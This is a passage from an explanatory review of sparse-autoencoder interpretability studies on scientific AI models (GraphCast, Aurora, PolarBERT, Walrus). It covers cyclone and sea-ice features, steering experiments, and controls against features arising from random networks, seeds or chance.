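The untrained copy of GraphCast gave the same peaks, so the rhythms are not evidence of learning. Among the 20 most active features from each network, the trained network's seemed to move with the weather, while the untrained network's mostly marked fixed regions of the globe. This difference is evidence of learning, but MacMillan and Ouellette judged it by eye and did not score the untrained network's features against the cyclone labels.

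### Sea ice or season?

One feature in GraphCast rose and fell with the extent of Arctic sea ice, and another with the extent of Antarctic sea ice. GraphCast neither receives sea ice as an input nor predicts it. MacMillan and Ouellette therefore suggest that the model infers sea ice, though they acknowledge that they showed only a correlation.

Season could produce the same correlation. As Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, weather models of this kind know each point's position and the time of year. If the date enters as a sine and a cosine, a weighted sum can produce a yearly wave that peaks in any month:

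$$a\sin\theta + b\cos\theta = R\,\sin(\theta + \varphi)$$

where $\theta$ completes one circle a year, and $a$ and $b$ fix the wave's height $R$ and its timing $\varphi$. Arctic ice peaks around March, and a feature that combined such a wave with high latitude would follow it closely without any information about ice.

GraphCast could also locate sea ice through a simple kind of inference from temperature. It receives a map of land and sea, along with the air temperature two meters above the surface. Winter air is usually much colder over thick ice than over open water, so a feature for very cold air over ocean would roughly outline the ice.

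Unusual years such as 2012, when Arctic ice shrank to a record low in September, could help separate these explanations. One could subtract the average for each calendar day from both the feature's activity and the ice extent, then check whether the remainders still match. They would not match if the feature followed only the date. If they did match, the next step would be to compare icy and ice-free places with the same air temperature. MacMillan and Ouellette's overlaid curves cannot distinguish these cases. They show that signals matching sea ice can be recovered from GraphCast, but the claim that GraphCast infers ice is still a reasonable guess.

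### Cyclones, rivers and blocked weather

The cyclone feature is stronger evidence because cyclones don't follow the calendar so closely. It tracked individual storms, including Hurricane Ida at landfall in 2021 and Typhoon Hagibis in the Pacific in 2019. Its F1 was 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best neuron, so the SAE separated something that individual neurons mix together. MacMillan and Ouellette did not compare it with a simple rule applied to the input, such as low pressure combined with strong wind, so the score does not show how much GraphCast's training added.

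The score also depends on dictionary size. SAEs with 2,048 or 4,096 entries did best, and larger ones did worse. MacMillan and Ouellette suspect that the larger ones split cyclones into separate features for hurricanes, typhoons and so on, as ESMC's larger dictionaries split metal-binding sites.

The features for atmospheric rivers performed less well. A single neuron reached an F1 of 0.30, higher than the best feature from one of the SAEs. MacMillan and Ouellette think this may be because atmospheric rivers are so closely tied to the amount of water vapor in the air.

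No good feature was found in GraphCast for atmospheric blocking, in which a stationary area of high pressure diverts the usual weather for days. The best F1 was 0.1. One possible reason is that a blocking event is defined partly by how long it lasts, and GraphCast's input covers only two moments six hours apart. The failure matters for the general claim because blocking was one of only three kinds of event in the labeled dataset.

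### Strengthening a hurricane

To test whether GraphCast uses the cyclone feature, MacMillan and Ouellette rescaled it while the model forecast Ida. Write $a$ for the feature's strength at a mesh point and $\phi$ for its direction. Their procedure amounts to replacing the activation $h$ with

$$h' = h + \gamma\, a\, \phi$$

They set $\gamma$ to 0, ±0.05, ±0.1 and ±0.5, and applied the change at layer 8 in each of the 40 steps of a ten-day forecast. Positive values strengthened the storm and negative values weakened it, with larger values having larger effects in both directions. At +0.5 the storm grew without limit. At the other settings it kept roughly to its path and died away over land. All the other cyclones they tried responded similarly.

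They then checked the altered forecasts against physical laws. One was conservation of mass, which requires air flowing into a region to flow out again, and another was hydrostatic balance, in which pressure differences with height support the weight of the air. Both held about as well as before for most settings. The most specific check concerned the balance of forces around a hurricane's eye:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + f v$$

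The left side is the inward force from the slope of a pressure surface, whose height is $Z$ at distance $r$ from the eye. The right side is the sum of the outward forces on air circling at speed $v$, where $f$ represents the Earth's rotation.

For air circling 50 km from the eye at 50 meters per second, at about Ida's latitude, a 10% increase in wind requires a pressure gradient about 20% steeper to keep the air on its circle. A feature that increased only the wind would break this balance. At intermediate settings, GraphCast's wind and pressure changed together as the equation requires.

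This is better evidence of use than a stronger storm alone, but it has two possible explanations. The feature might represent the storm as a unit, including its wind and pressure, or the later layers might restore the balance after any modest disturbance, which MacMillan and Ouellette call self-repair. Pushing along random directions would help distinguish the two, because if the balance survived those pushes too, its survival would be only weak evidence about this feature. The balance also holds in other large rotating storms, so it doesn't show whether the feature is specific to hurricanes. Because the method multiplies the feature's existing strength, it changes nothing where the feature is inactive, so it can't show whether adding the feature over a calm sea would start a storm.

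### One storm, many features

The study used one SAE at a time, which leaves open whether the cyclone feature belongs to GraphCast or to a particular SAE. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*. They took 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019, covering 2,115 time points at six-hour intervals, and trained SAEs of the same size as before from five random starts on each of the 16 layers, for a total of 80 SAEs.

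They scored every feature on three properties of a storm. For position, they calculated an F1 score at each moment between the points where the feature was active and the area of gale-force winds, then took the median. Their scores are therefore not directly comparable with MacMillan and Ouellette's. For intensity, they compared the feature's peak strength inside the storm with how far the pressure there fell below normal, after rescaling both from 0 to 1. For pressure structure, they used a rank correlation to test whether the feature was strongest where the pressure was lowest.

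The leading feature in the main layer-8 dictionary had a median position F1 of 0.512 and a correlation with pressure structure of 0.644. It was weak early in Hurricane Dorian's life in 2019, reached an F1 of 0.846 near the storm's peak, and weakened again while the storm was still present, so it does not simply mark every cyclone.

To measure how widely each property spread across the dictionary, Liu and colleagues used an effective number of features. Give feature $i$ a share $p_i$ of the total score for a property. Then

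$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

This is the number of equally good features that would spread the score as widely as the actual, unequal features do. Four features with equal shares of the score give 4. If one has 70% and three others have 10% each, the result is about 1.9.

| Property | Whole main dictionary (4,096 features) | Top four features, across the five layer-8 SAEs |
|---|---|---|
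| Position | 18.5 | 3.1 to 3.9 |
| Intensity | 703.1 | 2.6 to 4.0 |
| Pressure structure | 59.5 | 1.2 to 2.9 |

The overlap between position and pressure structure was more concentrated, with an effective number of 4.4 across the main dictionary. Liu and colleagues conclude that information about a storm is spread out but partly bundled.

The figure of 703 for intensity probably reflects the scoring method more than how GraphCast represents a storm's strength. A feature was credited if its rescaled peak was closer to the storm's rescaled intensity than zero was. A feature that responded equally to every storm could meet that standard without tracking intensity.

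Across the five layer-8 SAEs, the leading feature's position F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and its lead over the runner-up ranged from 0.027 to 0.308. The dictionary chosen for detailed study had the highest score, so a researcher who had trained only one of the others might have reported a much weaker cyclone feature. The most solid recurring result is that, in all 80 dictionaries, the feature that best matched a storm's position also had a positive median correlation with its pressure structure. The ranges for the top four features are less informative because their effective number cannot exceed 4. Liu and colleagues chose that group size after inspecting the main dictionary, and they didn't test other dictionary sizes or sparsity settings.

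### Looking six hours ahead

Liu and colleagues also tested whether features match the storm's current or future state. They compared the same leading feature from each layer with the storm at the time of the input and six hours later. The features matched the storm's later position better than its current position only from layer 8 onward. The same switch occurred for pressure structure at layer 9, while intensity showed no clear change.

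A cyclone often moves 100 km or more in six hours, about the distance between neighboring mesh points, so the shift is physically small. It still matters for the learned test because the input doesn't include the storm's future position, so a feature that matches that position better than the present one does more than copy the wind map. A fair baseline would extend the storm's track in a straight line from the two input states, since this simple calculation could also predict some of the movement.

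Beylich and colleagues found a similar progression in the whole forecast. They used a trained linear map to convert the activations after each layer into the form the decoder expects, then decoded them into weather maps. In GraphCast, the early layers made broad, smooth corrections, and later layers adjusted finer detail. In one example, the largest changes to a measure of mid-level pressure fell from about 300 units in the first layers to about 40 near the end.

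Even with no layers between encoder and decoder, GraphCast's error for most variables was 30–70% of the error from assuming that the weather stays the same. Beylich and colleagues infer that the encoder and decoder contribute much of the forecast. Some of that skill may come from the trained map, which learned to imitate the final activations. However, the map is the same everywhere on the globe, so it cannot move information from one place to another.

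The maps were necessary because a neuron could represent different things in early and later layers. A direction that represents cyclones at layer 8 may therefore not represent them at layer 14.

Neither study shows that the forecast depends on the features. Liu and colleagues state that their matches establish correspondence rather than use.

### Aurora and other weather models

Aurora, Microsoft's weather model, is a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters trained on a mixture of weather records, forecasts and climate simulations. It is closer to a foundation model than GraphCast because researchers have adapted it to other tasks, including forecasting air pollution.

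Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026) examined a small version of the weather model Aurora in *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* They averaged its activations over the United States for days in 2005 and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The first direction separated winter from summer and accounted for 24.1% of the variation. It barely changed when they resampled the data 1,000 times.

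Storms did not stand out in the same way. Kasteleyn and Lucic compared 17 days with winds of at least 24 meters per second with 30 calm days, and the two groups overlapped even along the direction between their averages. This is compatible with the GraphCast results because principal component analysis favors whatever changes most, while an SAE can reserve an entry for something rare. A storm that covers a small part of the map for a few days changes little in a nationwide average. Kasteleyn and Lucic warn that their small sample and their reliance on wind speed alone limit the result, since high wind need not mean a coherent storm.

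They next used an attribution method that works backwards through the network to trace which inputs mattered to Aurora's internal representation of Europe during the Great Storm of 1987. The most important inputs lay at the storm's head and along its fronts. Masking the top 1% of inputs changed the pressure forecast 3.31 times as much as masking a random 1%. Masking a compact patch of the same size elsewhere would be a stricter comparison, because random points are more scattered than a storm. The test also covered only one storm.

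In *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, Richards and Balan (2025) used linear probes to look for representations of the land-sea boundary, extreme temperatures and atmospheric instability. They report that Aurora learns physically consistent features but handles the rarest events poorly. The land-sea result is weak evidence of learning because Beylich and colleagues list a land-sea map among Aurora's inputs. Temperature is also an input. Instability is more interesting because it depends on how temperature and moisture change with height.

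*Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (2026) describes one sparse autoencoder for each of the 48 transformer blocks in the air-pollution version of Aurora. The researchers deleted ten features that accounted for much of the variation at individual locations and chose two of these for steering.

In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) questions whether ordinary SAEs suit the atmosphere, because they apply the same cutoff rule to every feature, whereas a weather pattern may appear suddenly past a threshold and then level off. Cheon let each feature learn its own response curve and tested the design on SONNY, a small weather transformer. The new SAE kept 975 of its 1,024 features in use, compared with 566 for a standard one, but the standard one reconstructed the activations slightly better (86.6% of the variance, against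 84.2%).

One of the new features was most active over western Europe on June 27, 2019, at the height of a record heatwave. The closest match in the standard SAE was 51 degrees away, over the Middle East. But both SAEs placed a feature within 3 degrees of Typhoon Mangkhut in 2018, so the standard method was adequate for a compact storm. Steering changed temperature forecasts by up to 3 degrees in the expected regions. Cheon's decoder still adds fixed directions, so the result challenges how SAEs detect features more than the idea that features are directions.

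These are early results from a small field. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* noted in April 2026 that researchers had not yet applied such methods extensively to weather models.

### A neutrino model

Neutrinos are particles with very little mass that usually pass through matter without interacting with it. IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice, records the faint light that appears when a neutrino strikes an atom. An event is an irregular list of light pulses, each with a time, a brightness and a sensor number. A flag marks pulses that the electronics did not fully record, which are more likely to be noise.

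PolarBERT is an eight-layer transformer for these events. Its developers first trained it to predict hidden sensors and the total amount of light, then to estimate the direction the neutrino came from. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues trained an SAE with 1,024 entries on the 256 numbers that summarize each event. They used a million simulated events, with separate groups for training the SAE, checking its reconstructions, finding candidate features, confirming them and intervening on them.

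Each candidate feature also had to pass a comparison between events with similar brightness, pulse counts and directions. If clean events tend to be brighter, a feature for brightness will otherwise look like a feature for cleanliness. Most of the 1,024 features matched none of the concepts tested, and only a few passed every check. The clearest was active for bright events with few flagged pulses. It scored 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, and 0.79 after the strictest matching. It became less active when the researchers injected artificial noise pulses into events, as expected from its label.

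They repeated the search with four SAEs trained from different random starts. All four had a version of the bright-and-clean feature, and it passed every check in three of them. A feature for noisy events passed in only one. Even so, the bright-and-clean feature is only modest evidence of concept formation, because the flag is an input and total light was a training target.

PolarBERT's direction estimate hardly depended on the feature. Deleting it changed the error by 0.03 degrees, about the same as deleting unrelated features, whereas replacing the whole summary with an average changed the output by 56 degrees. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a new output module on the same frozen summary to predict the error of each direction estimate. Deleting the feature raised the predicted error by roughly a third, and the effect appeared with all four SAEs. Keeping the 20% of events with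 the lowest predicted error cut the median error from 51.3 degrees to 3.2, while keeping the brightest 20% cut it only to 20.2.

The researchers conclude that a feature is "represented but not used" only in relation to a particular task, so a test of use must specify the task. However, they added the error module themselves. Like the classifiers that Stevens and colleagues attached to image models, it shows that the information is usable but not that PolarBERT relied on it.

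The direction estimate did depend on two things with no clear physical meaning. One was an SAE feature that on average grew with brightness but could not be used to tell a bright event from a dim one. Deleting it raised the error on bright, clean events by 15 degrees, and strengthening it also made the estimate worse. A researcher who steered the feature and checked only whether the output changed would have mistaken it for a brightness concept. The other was a direction in the estimate's input that accounted for 98% of the estimate's total sensitivity to that input. This direction was nearly identical in two separate sets of events but lined up with none of the named features. A minority of events produced the 98%, and for the typical event the direction explained almost none of the sensitivity.

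## Do the features come from training, or from the data and the method?

A feature that matches a human concept may not come from training at all, because the match can come from the input, the SAE or chance. Researchers have tested these possibilities mostly on language models, and the results suggest caution in work on other kinds of data.

### What an untrained network gives

The random-weights control repeats an analysis on a copy of the network that has learned nothing. If both copies yield the same kind of feature, training doesn't explain it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on Pythia, a family of public language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

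- the model as it stood before any training, from weights that its developers had saved
- the trained model with every weight replaced by a random number, drawn to match the mean and variance of the original weights
- the same, but with the trained word embeddings left in place
- the trained model with its input scrambled, so that a word received a fresh random vector each time it appeared

The last version is a check on the scoring, because features of pure noise should score no better than guessing.

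They trained SAEs on the layers of each version and sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge which words in a set of passages had been marked correctly. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the scrambled version scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random networks was wider for the smallest models, which agrees with an earlier finding by Anthropic researchers that such scores separate trained from random transformers with a single layer.

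How the network was randomized also mattered. Networks with re-drawn weights resembled the trained network more closely than the network before training did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the overall size of the weights, which re-drawing preserves. A study that uses only a freshly initialized network may therefore have a control that is easier to beat.

One measure did separate the networks. For each feature, let $p_t$ be the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$, a word or piece of a word. The entropy

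$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

is 0 for a feature that responds to a single token and about 2.1 for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained networks, the average entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random networks it stayed low, so their features were mostly detectors of one or a few tokens. Such features are easy to describe, which helps explain their high scores. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained networks, only that the average description score doesn't show it.

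### Why random layers leave readable features

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the input is already in superposition and random layers preserve it. A passage of text uses only a few of the many possible words and topics. Write its features as a list $z$ of mostly zeros, and its input vector as $x = Dz$ plus a little noise, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions. A random layer with weights $W$ gives

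$$Wx = (WD)\,z + \text{noise}$$

The directions change from $D$ to $WD$, but the sparse list $z$ stays the same, so an SAE can still find it. In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, a random matrix would turn and stretch the three rays, but they would still be three separate rays.

The other explanation is that random layers themselves create structure that looks sparse. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through an untrained two-layer network and trained SAEs on its input and output. At the input, data built from sparse features were much easier to rebuild from a few dictionary entries than random noise with the same mean and spread, but at the output this difference nearly disappeared. Word vectors also became easier to rebuild after passing through the random network. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in real transformers.

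If the first explanation is right, the problem should be worst where input symbols already correspond to human concepts. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study of chess by Karvonen and colleagues, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that a rare word such as "serendipitous" is already a sparse concept in the text, whereas a knight fork need not be rare in a chess game. No single number on a weather grid marks a cyclone, so a random network should have more trouble producing a cyclone feature than a feature for one word.

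Proteins fall in between, because single amino acids are symbols but binding sites and domains are patterns of many. Features from Simon and Zou's shuffled copy of ESM-2 matched no Swiss-Prot concepts, but hundreds of them still matched a single type of amino acid. This is the same result as in Pythia, with amino acids in place of words. The shuffled network could pass on which amino acids it received, but not the patterns they form.

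Swiss-Prot's labels are also a harder test than Llama's descriptions, because curators wrote the labels without seeing the features. Llama wrote each description to fit its feature, so a detector for any one word can score well. Biohub's named features for ESMC have the same weakness, since GPT-5 fitted each description to its feature. Heap and colleagues' results suggest that a random network's features might also receive convincing names.

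### SAEs with random parts

An SAE's own contribution needs a separate control. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial activations, for which they knew the right answer. They drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. About 20 features were present at a time. They then gave four types of SAE every advantage, with exactly 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones.

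In the more realistic setting, the most common feature appeared about once in 16 activations and the rarest about once in 300,000. All four SAEs reached an explained variance of about 71%, meaning that their squared error was about 29% of the total variation. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. So good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the features that generated the data, especially the rare ones. GraphCast's SAEs are also top-k, but storm features are rare, so this caution still applies to them.

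When every feature was equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three recovered almost none. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this success to the top-k SAE's strict limit on active features. Its advantage did not carry over to a real language model.

Real activations come with no list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped ones. An SAE's decoder holds the direction of each feature, and its encoder decides which inputs activate it. The baselines were:

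1. Frozen decoder. The feature directions are random and never change, and the encoder learns to use them.
2. Soft-frozen decoder. The directions start random and can turn, but their cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees.
3. Frozen encoder. The pattern that activates each feature is random and fixed, and the SAE learns only its cutoffs and decoder.

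They trained these on Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3 8B. One test picked the single feature that best separated two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and measured how accurately it classified them. Another tried to edit one fact, so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still describe its people as speaking French. For one common type of SAE at a middle layer of Gemma, the results were as follows:

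| SAE | Explained variance | Best single feature (guessing = 0.5) | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the headline comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 against the trained SAE's 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on classification and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. These figures overstate how well the baselines did, because the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines. The frozen decoder nearly matched the trained SAE at classification but was much worse at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse.

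The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Suppose a direction starts at $w_0$, at right angles to a true feature $f$. Within the limit it can turn to

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,f$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $f$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction lying close enough to reach a given feature exactly is practically zero, which is correct, but a direction that leans most of the way towards a feature has still learned something about it. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a lean of 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

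The fully frozen versions give cleaner evidence. A dictionary of 73,728 random directions contains one that classifies texts nearly as well as the best learned feature, and Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary. The editing results are harder to judge because the test barely distinguished the versions at another layer of Gemma and in Llama, where they all scored between about 0.48 and 0.53. Over repeated runs, the trained SAE did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on classification and 20 of 30 on editing.

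Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP, the caption-trained image model, by looking at images that activated features in four layers. Some trained features were clearer in two of the layers, and many were ambiguous in the other two. Although the comparison was only by eye, it is a reason for caution about striking examples from image models.

### More demanding tests

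Random dictionaries fall further behind on some tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used a language model's SAE features to match terms that mean the same thing, including terms from different biomedical vocabularies. It compared them with 131,072 random directions, using a cutoff that kept about as many active as in the trained SAE. Each test item scored 1 divided by the rank of the correct match, so second place earned one half, and the scores were averaged. The trained SAE beat the random dictionary by 0.10 to 0.13 on three biomedical tests. The random dictionary did worse than the model's plain activations on every task.

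The result is more credible because the researchers committed beforehand to describing their contribution differently if the random dictionary came within noise of the SAE on at least 8 of 16 comparisons. However, their baseline was easier to beat than Korznikov and colleagues' frozen ones, because no part of it was trained.

A good test must also detect when a feature fails to respond to relevant text. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated a feature, then measured how often the feature responded (its sensitivity). Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. Human raters judged 79% of the texts that features had missed to be indistinguishable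 from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine examples. Tian and colleagues did not report a comparison with random SAEs, so it is unknown whether sensitivity would distinguish learned features from random ones.

### Different starts, different features

A random seed sets an SAE's initial weights. If SAEs uncovered a fixed set of features, the seed would not matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They paired the features of one SAE with those of another twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, each time choosing the pairing with the greatest total cosine similarity. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

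Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their features. Two with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Top-k SAEs were less stable than SAEs trained with the older penalty on total activation strength.

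Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. A single SAE therefore misses interpretable features, and Paulo and Belrose conclude that its dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a full list of what the model uses. The same caution applies to any count of concepts from one SAE, including Simon and Zou's count of matching features in ESM-2.

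Seed dependence also appears outside language. Two SAEs trained on the speech model HuBERT shared about half their features. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied small networks trained to satisfy the equations of a physical system, with three SAEs trained on each. The best pairing of features across SAEs gave an average similarity of only about 0.35, and in a layer with few neurons, pairing random directions could give a similarity about that high. The paper also reports that causal effects stayed about as concentrated in a few features when the physics networks were retrained from new seeds.

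*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs across models, layers, dictionary sizes and designs. Stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and make predictions, while unstable ones had little effect and responded mostly to rare surface forms. The individual directions of the unstable features differed each time, but they clustered in the same low-dimensional regions of activation space.

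Suppose a weather model stores the time of day as a position on a circle. One SAE might place its entries at midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., and another at 4 a.m., noon and 8 p.m. Each entry is then 60 degrees from the nearest entries in the other SAE, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so Paulo and Belrose's rule would count all six as unshared. But both SAEs have found the same circle, so when a feature fails to recur across seeds, that is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

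A feature that recurs across several SAEs is less likely to be a fluke of one SAE, but its recurrence is weak evidence that the network learned it in training. Several SAEs trained on the same untrained network might well find the same single-word features.

### Matches by luck

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that an SAE has 10,000 features and a database has 100 labels. Suppose also that an unrelated feature and label have a one in 10,000 chance of passing the cutoff for a match. The expected number of false matches is

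$$10{,}000 \times 100 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 100$$

On average, one feature matches each label by chance. Some labels match several features and others match none, so about 63 of the 100 labels would have at least one match. Researchers could report a hundred "concept features" in a network that represented none of the concepts.

Testing on fresh data removes nearly all the pairs that passed by chance. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing again, so the expected number that pass twice is 100 × 1/10,000, or 0.01. This works only if the fresh data are independent of the original data. If the two sets contain close relatives of the same protein, or weather maps of the same storm six hours apart, a pair that passed by chance could pass again for the same reason.

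Fresh data can't remove a match that is real but doesn't depend on training. For example, a feature for the amino acid proline will match a label for proline-rich regions in any set of proteins. If the trained network has 900 matches after the fresh-data check and its untrained copy has 300, training would explain roughly 600 of the 900. The comparison should also be made label by label, because the two networks may match different labels.

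Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a more formal remedy, which statisticians call knockoffs. Each feature gets an artificial twin, designed to be correlated with the other features as the original is but generated without looking at the labels. A classifier then receives both, and the score for feature $j$ is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ are the weights that the classifier gives the feature and its twin. A useless feature is as likely to lose to its twin as to beat it. The number of features that score below $-t$ therefore estimates how many useless ones score above $t$. The method picks the smallest cutoff $t$ for which

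$$\frac{1 + \text{number with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number with } W_j \ge t} \le q$$

Here $q$ is the share of false discoveries that the researcher will accept on average.

With $q$ at 10%, Enkhbayar tested 512 of the most active features in Pythia-70M on positive and negative film reviews. The method kept 129, so at most 11 features can have scored below the matching negative cutoff. A real feature for legal vocabulary would fail a test on film reviews, so the result doesn't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The method's guarantee also relies on approximating the features with a bell-shaped distribution, although SAE features are mostly zero. Even an exact guarantee would control only for chance. It wouldn't show that the features come from training, because an untrained network could also have features that truly track sentiment words.

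### Which results outside language survive

*RumiFold* (2026) included a control in its rule for labeling the features of a language model trained to fold proteins and answer questions about them. It compared 16,384 features with 562 labels for positions in a protein and 8,714 for whole proteins, about 150 million pairs. A feature received a label only if it predicted that label on new proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did. Of the trained features, 13.7% received a label, compared with 1.1% for the untrained dictionary. If 1.1% is a fair estimate of how often features receive labels by chance, about 1 in 12 of the labels is false.

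That control tests the SAE, not the underlying network. The 13.7% also comes from a version of the model trained on Gene Ontology terms, which are among the labels, so some of the matches may reflect human annotations the model saw in training.

| Study and model | Control | Result | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou, ESM-2 | Shuffled weights, second set of proteins | No Swiss-Prot matches in the shuffled network | Features for sites, motifs and domains |
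| *RumiFold*, protein folding | Untrained dictionary, new proteins | 13.7% labeled, against 1.1% | Most labels, but the network's own training is untested |
| MacMillan and Ouellette, GraphCast | Untrained copy | Same daily and seasonal peaks | Neither cycles nor, so far, cyclones |
| Liu and colleagues, GraphCast | Five seeds per layer, later years | Best storm-position F1 from 0.35 to 0.51 | A cyclone feature of uncertain quality |
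| Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues, PolarBERT | Four seeds, separate events | Passed every check in three SAEs | The feature for bright, clean events |

The evidence that training produced a model's concepts is strongest for ESM-2. Shuffling its weights destroys their arrangement but keeps their values, so the trained and control networks don't differ in weight size. The matches between features and concepts also had to hold on a second set of proteins. Together these controls address the possibilities that the matches came from chance, from the amino acids themselves, or from the SAE's ability to make features out of anything. They do not show how many separate concepts ESM-2 has, because an SAE trained with another seed could divide the same activations differently.

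The evidence that training produced the features is weaker for GraphCast. Liu and colleagues trained their SAEs on the same years as the model, 1979 to 2017, and studied cyclones from 2018 and 2019, so neither network had seen the storms. However, they chose the leading feature by its score on those storms, so the score is somewhat optimistic. An F1 near 0.5 is very unlikely to be luck for an event as rare as a cyclone, and the feature appears under several seeds, so it is also unlikely to be a fluke of one SAE. But neither result shows what GraphCast's training contributed.

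PolarBERT's feature passed checks against chance and seed dependence, but those checks don't test whether the feature comes from training. The same is true of Alam's physics probe in VideoMAE.

The missing experiment for GraphCast would take little work, because the SAE for the untrained copy already exists. Researchers would only have to score its features against the same cyclone labels, then repeat the test with a copy whose weights they had shuffled. A best F1 near 0.01, the score of the best single neuron, would indicate that the cyclone feature comes from training. A score near 0.48 would mean that a random network can preserve the information about the storm already present in its wind and pressure inputs.

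## A fluid-simulation model: steering its predictions and carrying concepts across physical systems

Walrus, the simulation model that Fear and colleagues steered, lets researchers check whether a feature represents the same thing in different physical systems. They cannot check this for GraphCast's cyclone feature because GraphCast forecasts a single atmosphere. Polymathic AI, a research collaboration, trained Walrus on 19 kinds of simulation, including plasmas, sound waves and ordinary fluids. Most of the data came from The Well, a 15-terabyte collection.

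Walrus is a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters and 40 blocks. It takes several frames of a simulation and predicts how the physical fields will change by the next frame. It can then use its prediction as input for the following step. For two-dimensional simulations, it divides each frame into 32 × 32 patches and computes an activation for each one.

There is good reason to expect such a model to form concepts that apply across systems, because much the same mathematical term describes the diffusion of heat, smoke and dissolved chemicals. According to *Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations* (2026), training on many systems at once lets models learn these shared terms, so they need less data for a new problem.

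### Building a vortex direction

Fear and colleagues began with shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other at different speeds. The flow can stay smooth, or laminar, or the boundaries between layers can roll up into vortices. The simulations also follow a tracer, which the fluid carries along like dye. The method had four steps:

1. Choose two groups of simulations, one with vortices (18 combinations of settings) and one without (10 combinations).
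2. Run Walrus on them and record the activations after the last of its 40 blocks, just before the decoder turns activations into physical fields.
3. Normalize the activations at each position and take the difference of means between the two groups, $\Delta$.
4. During a new run, change every activation $h$ to

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert^2\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}$$

and rescale the result to the original length of $h$. Steering can therefore turn an activation but not lengthen it.

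This $\Delta$ contains a separate vector for every patch and time step, so it is closer to a template of where the two groups differ than to a single direction. Fear and colleagues also averaged these vectors into one, which they could add equally at every patch. This direction is the fairer test of the linear representation hypothesis.

The choice of groups raises a problem. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, a later study of Walrus, give the equations for these flows:

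$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = -u\cdot\nabla u - \nabla p + \nu\nabla^2 u, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial t} = -u\cdot\nabla s + D\,\nabla^2 s$$

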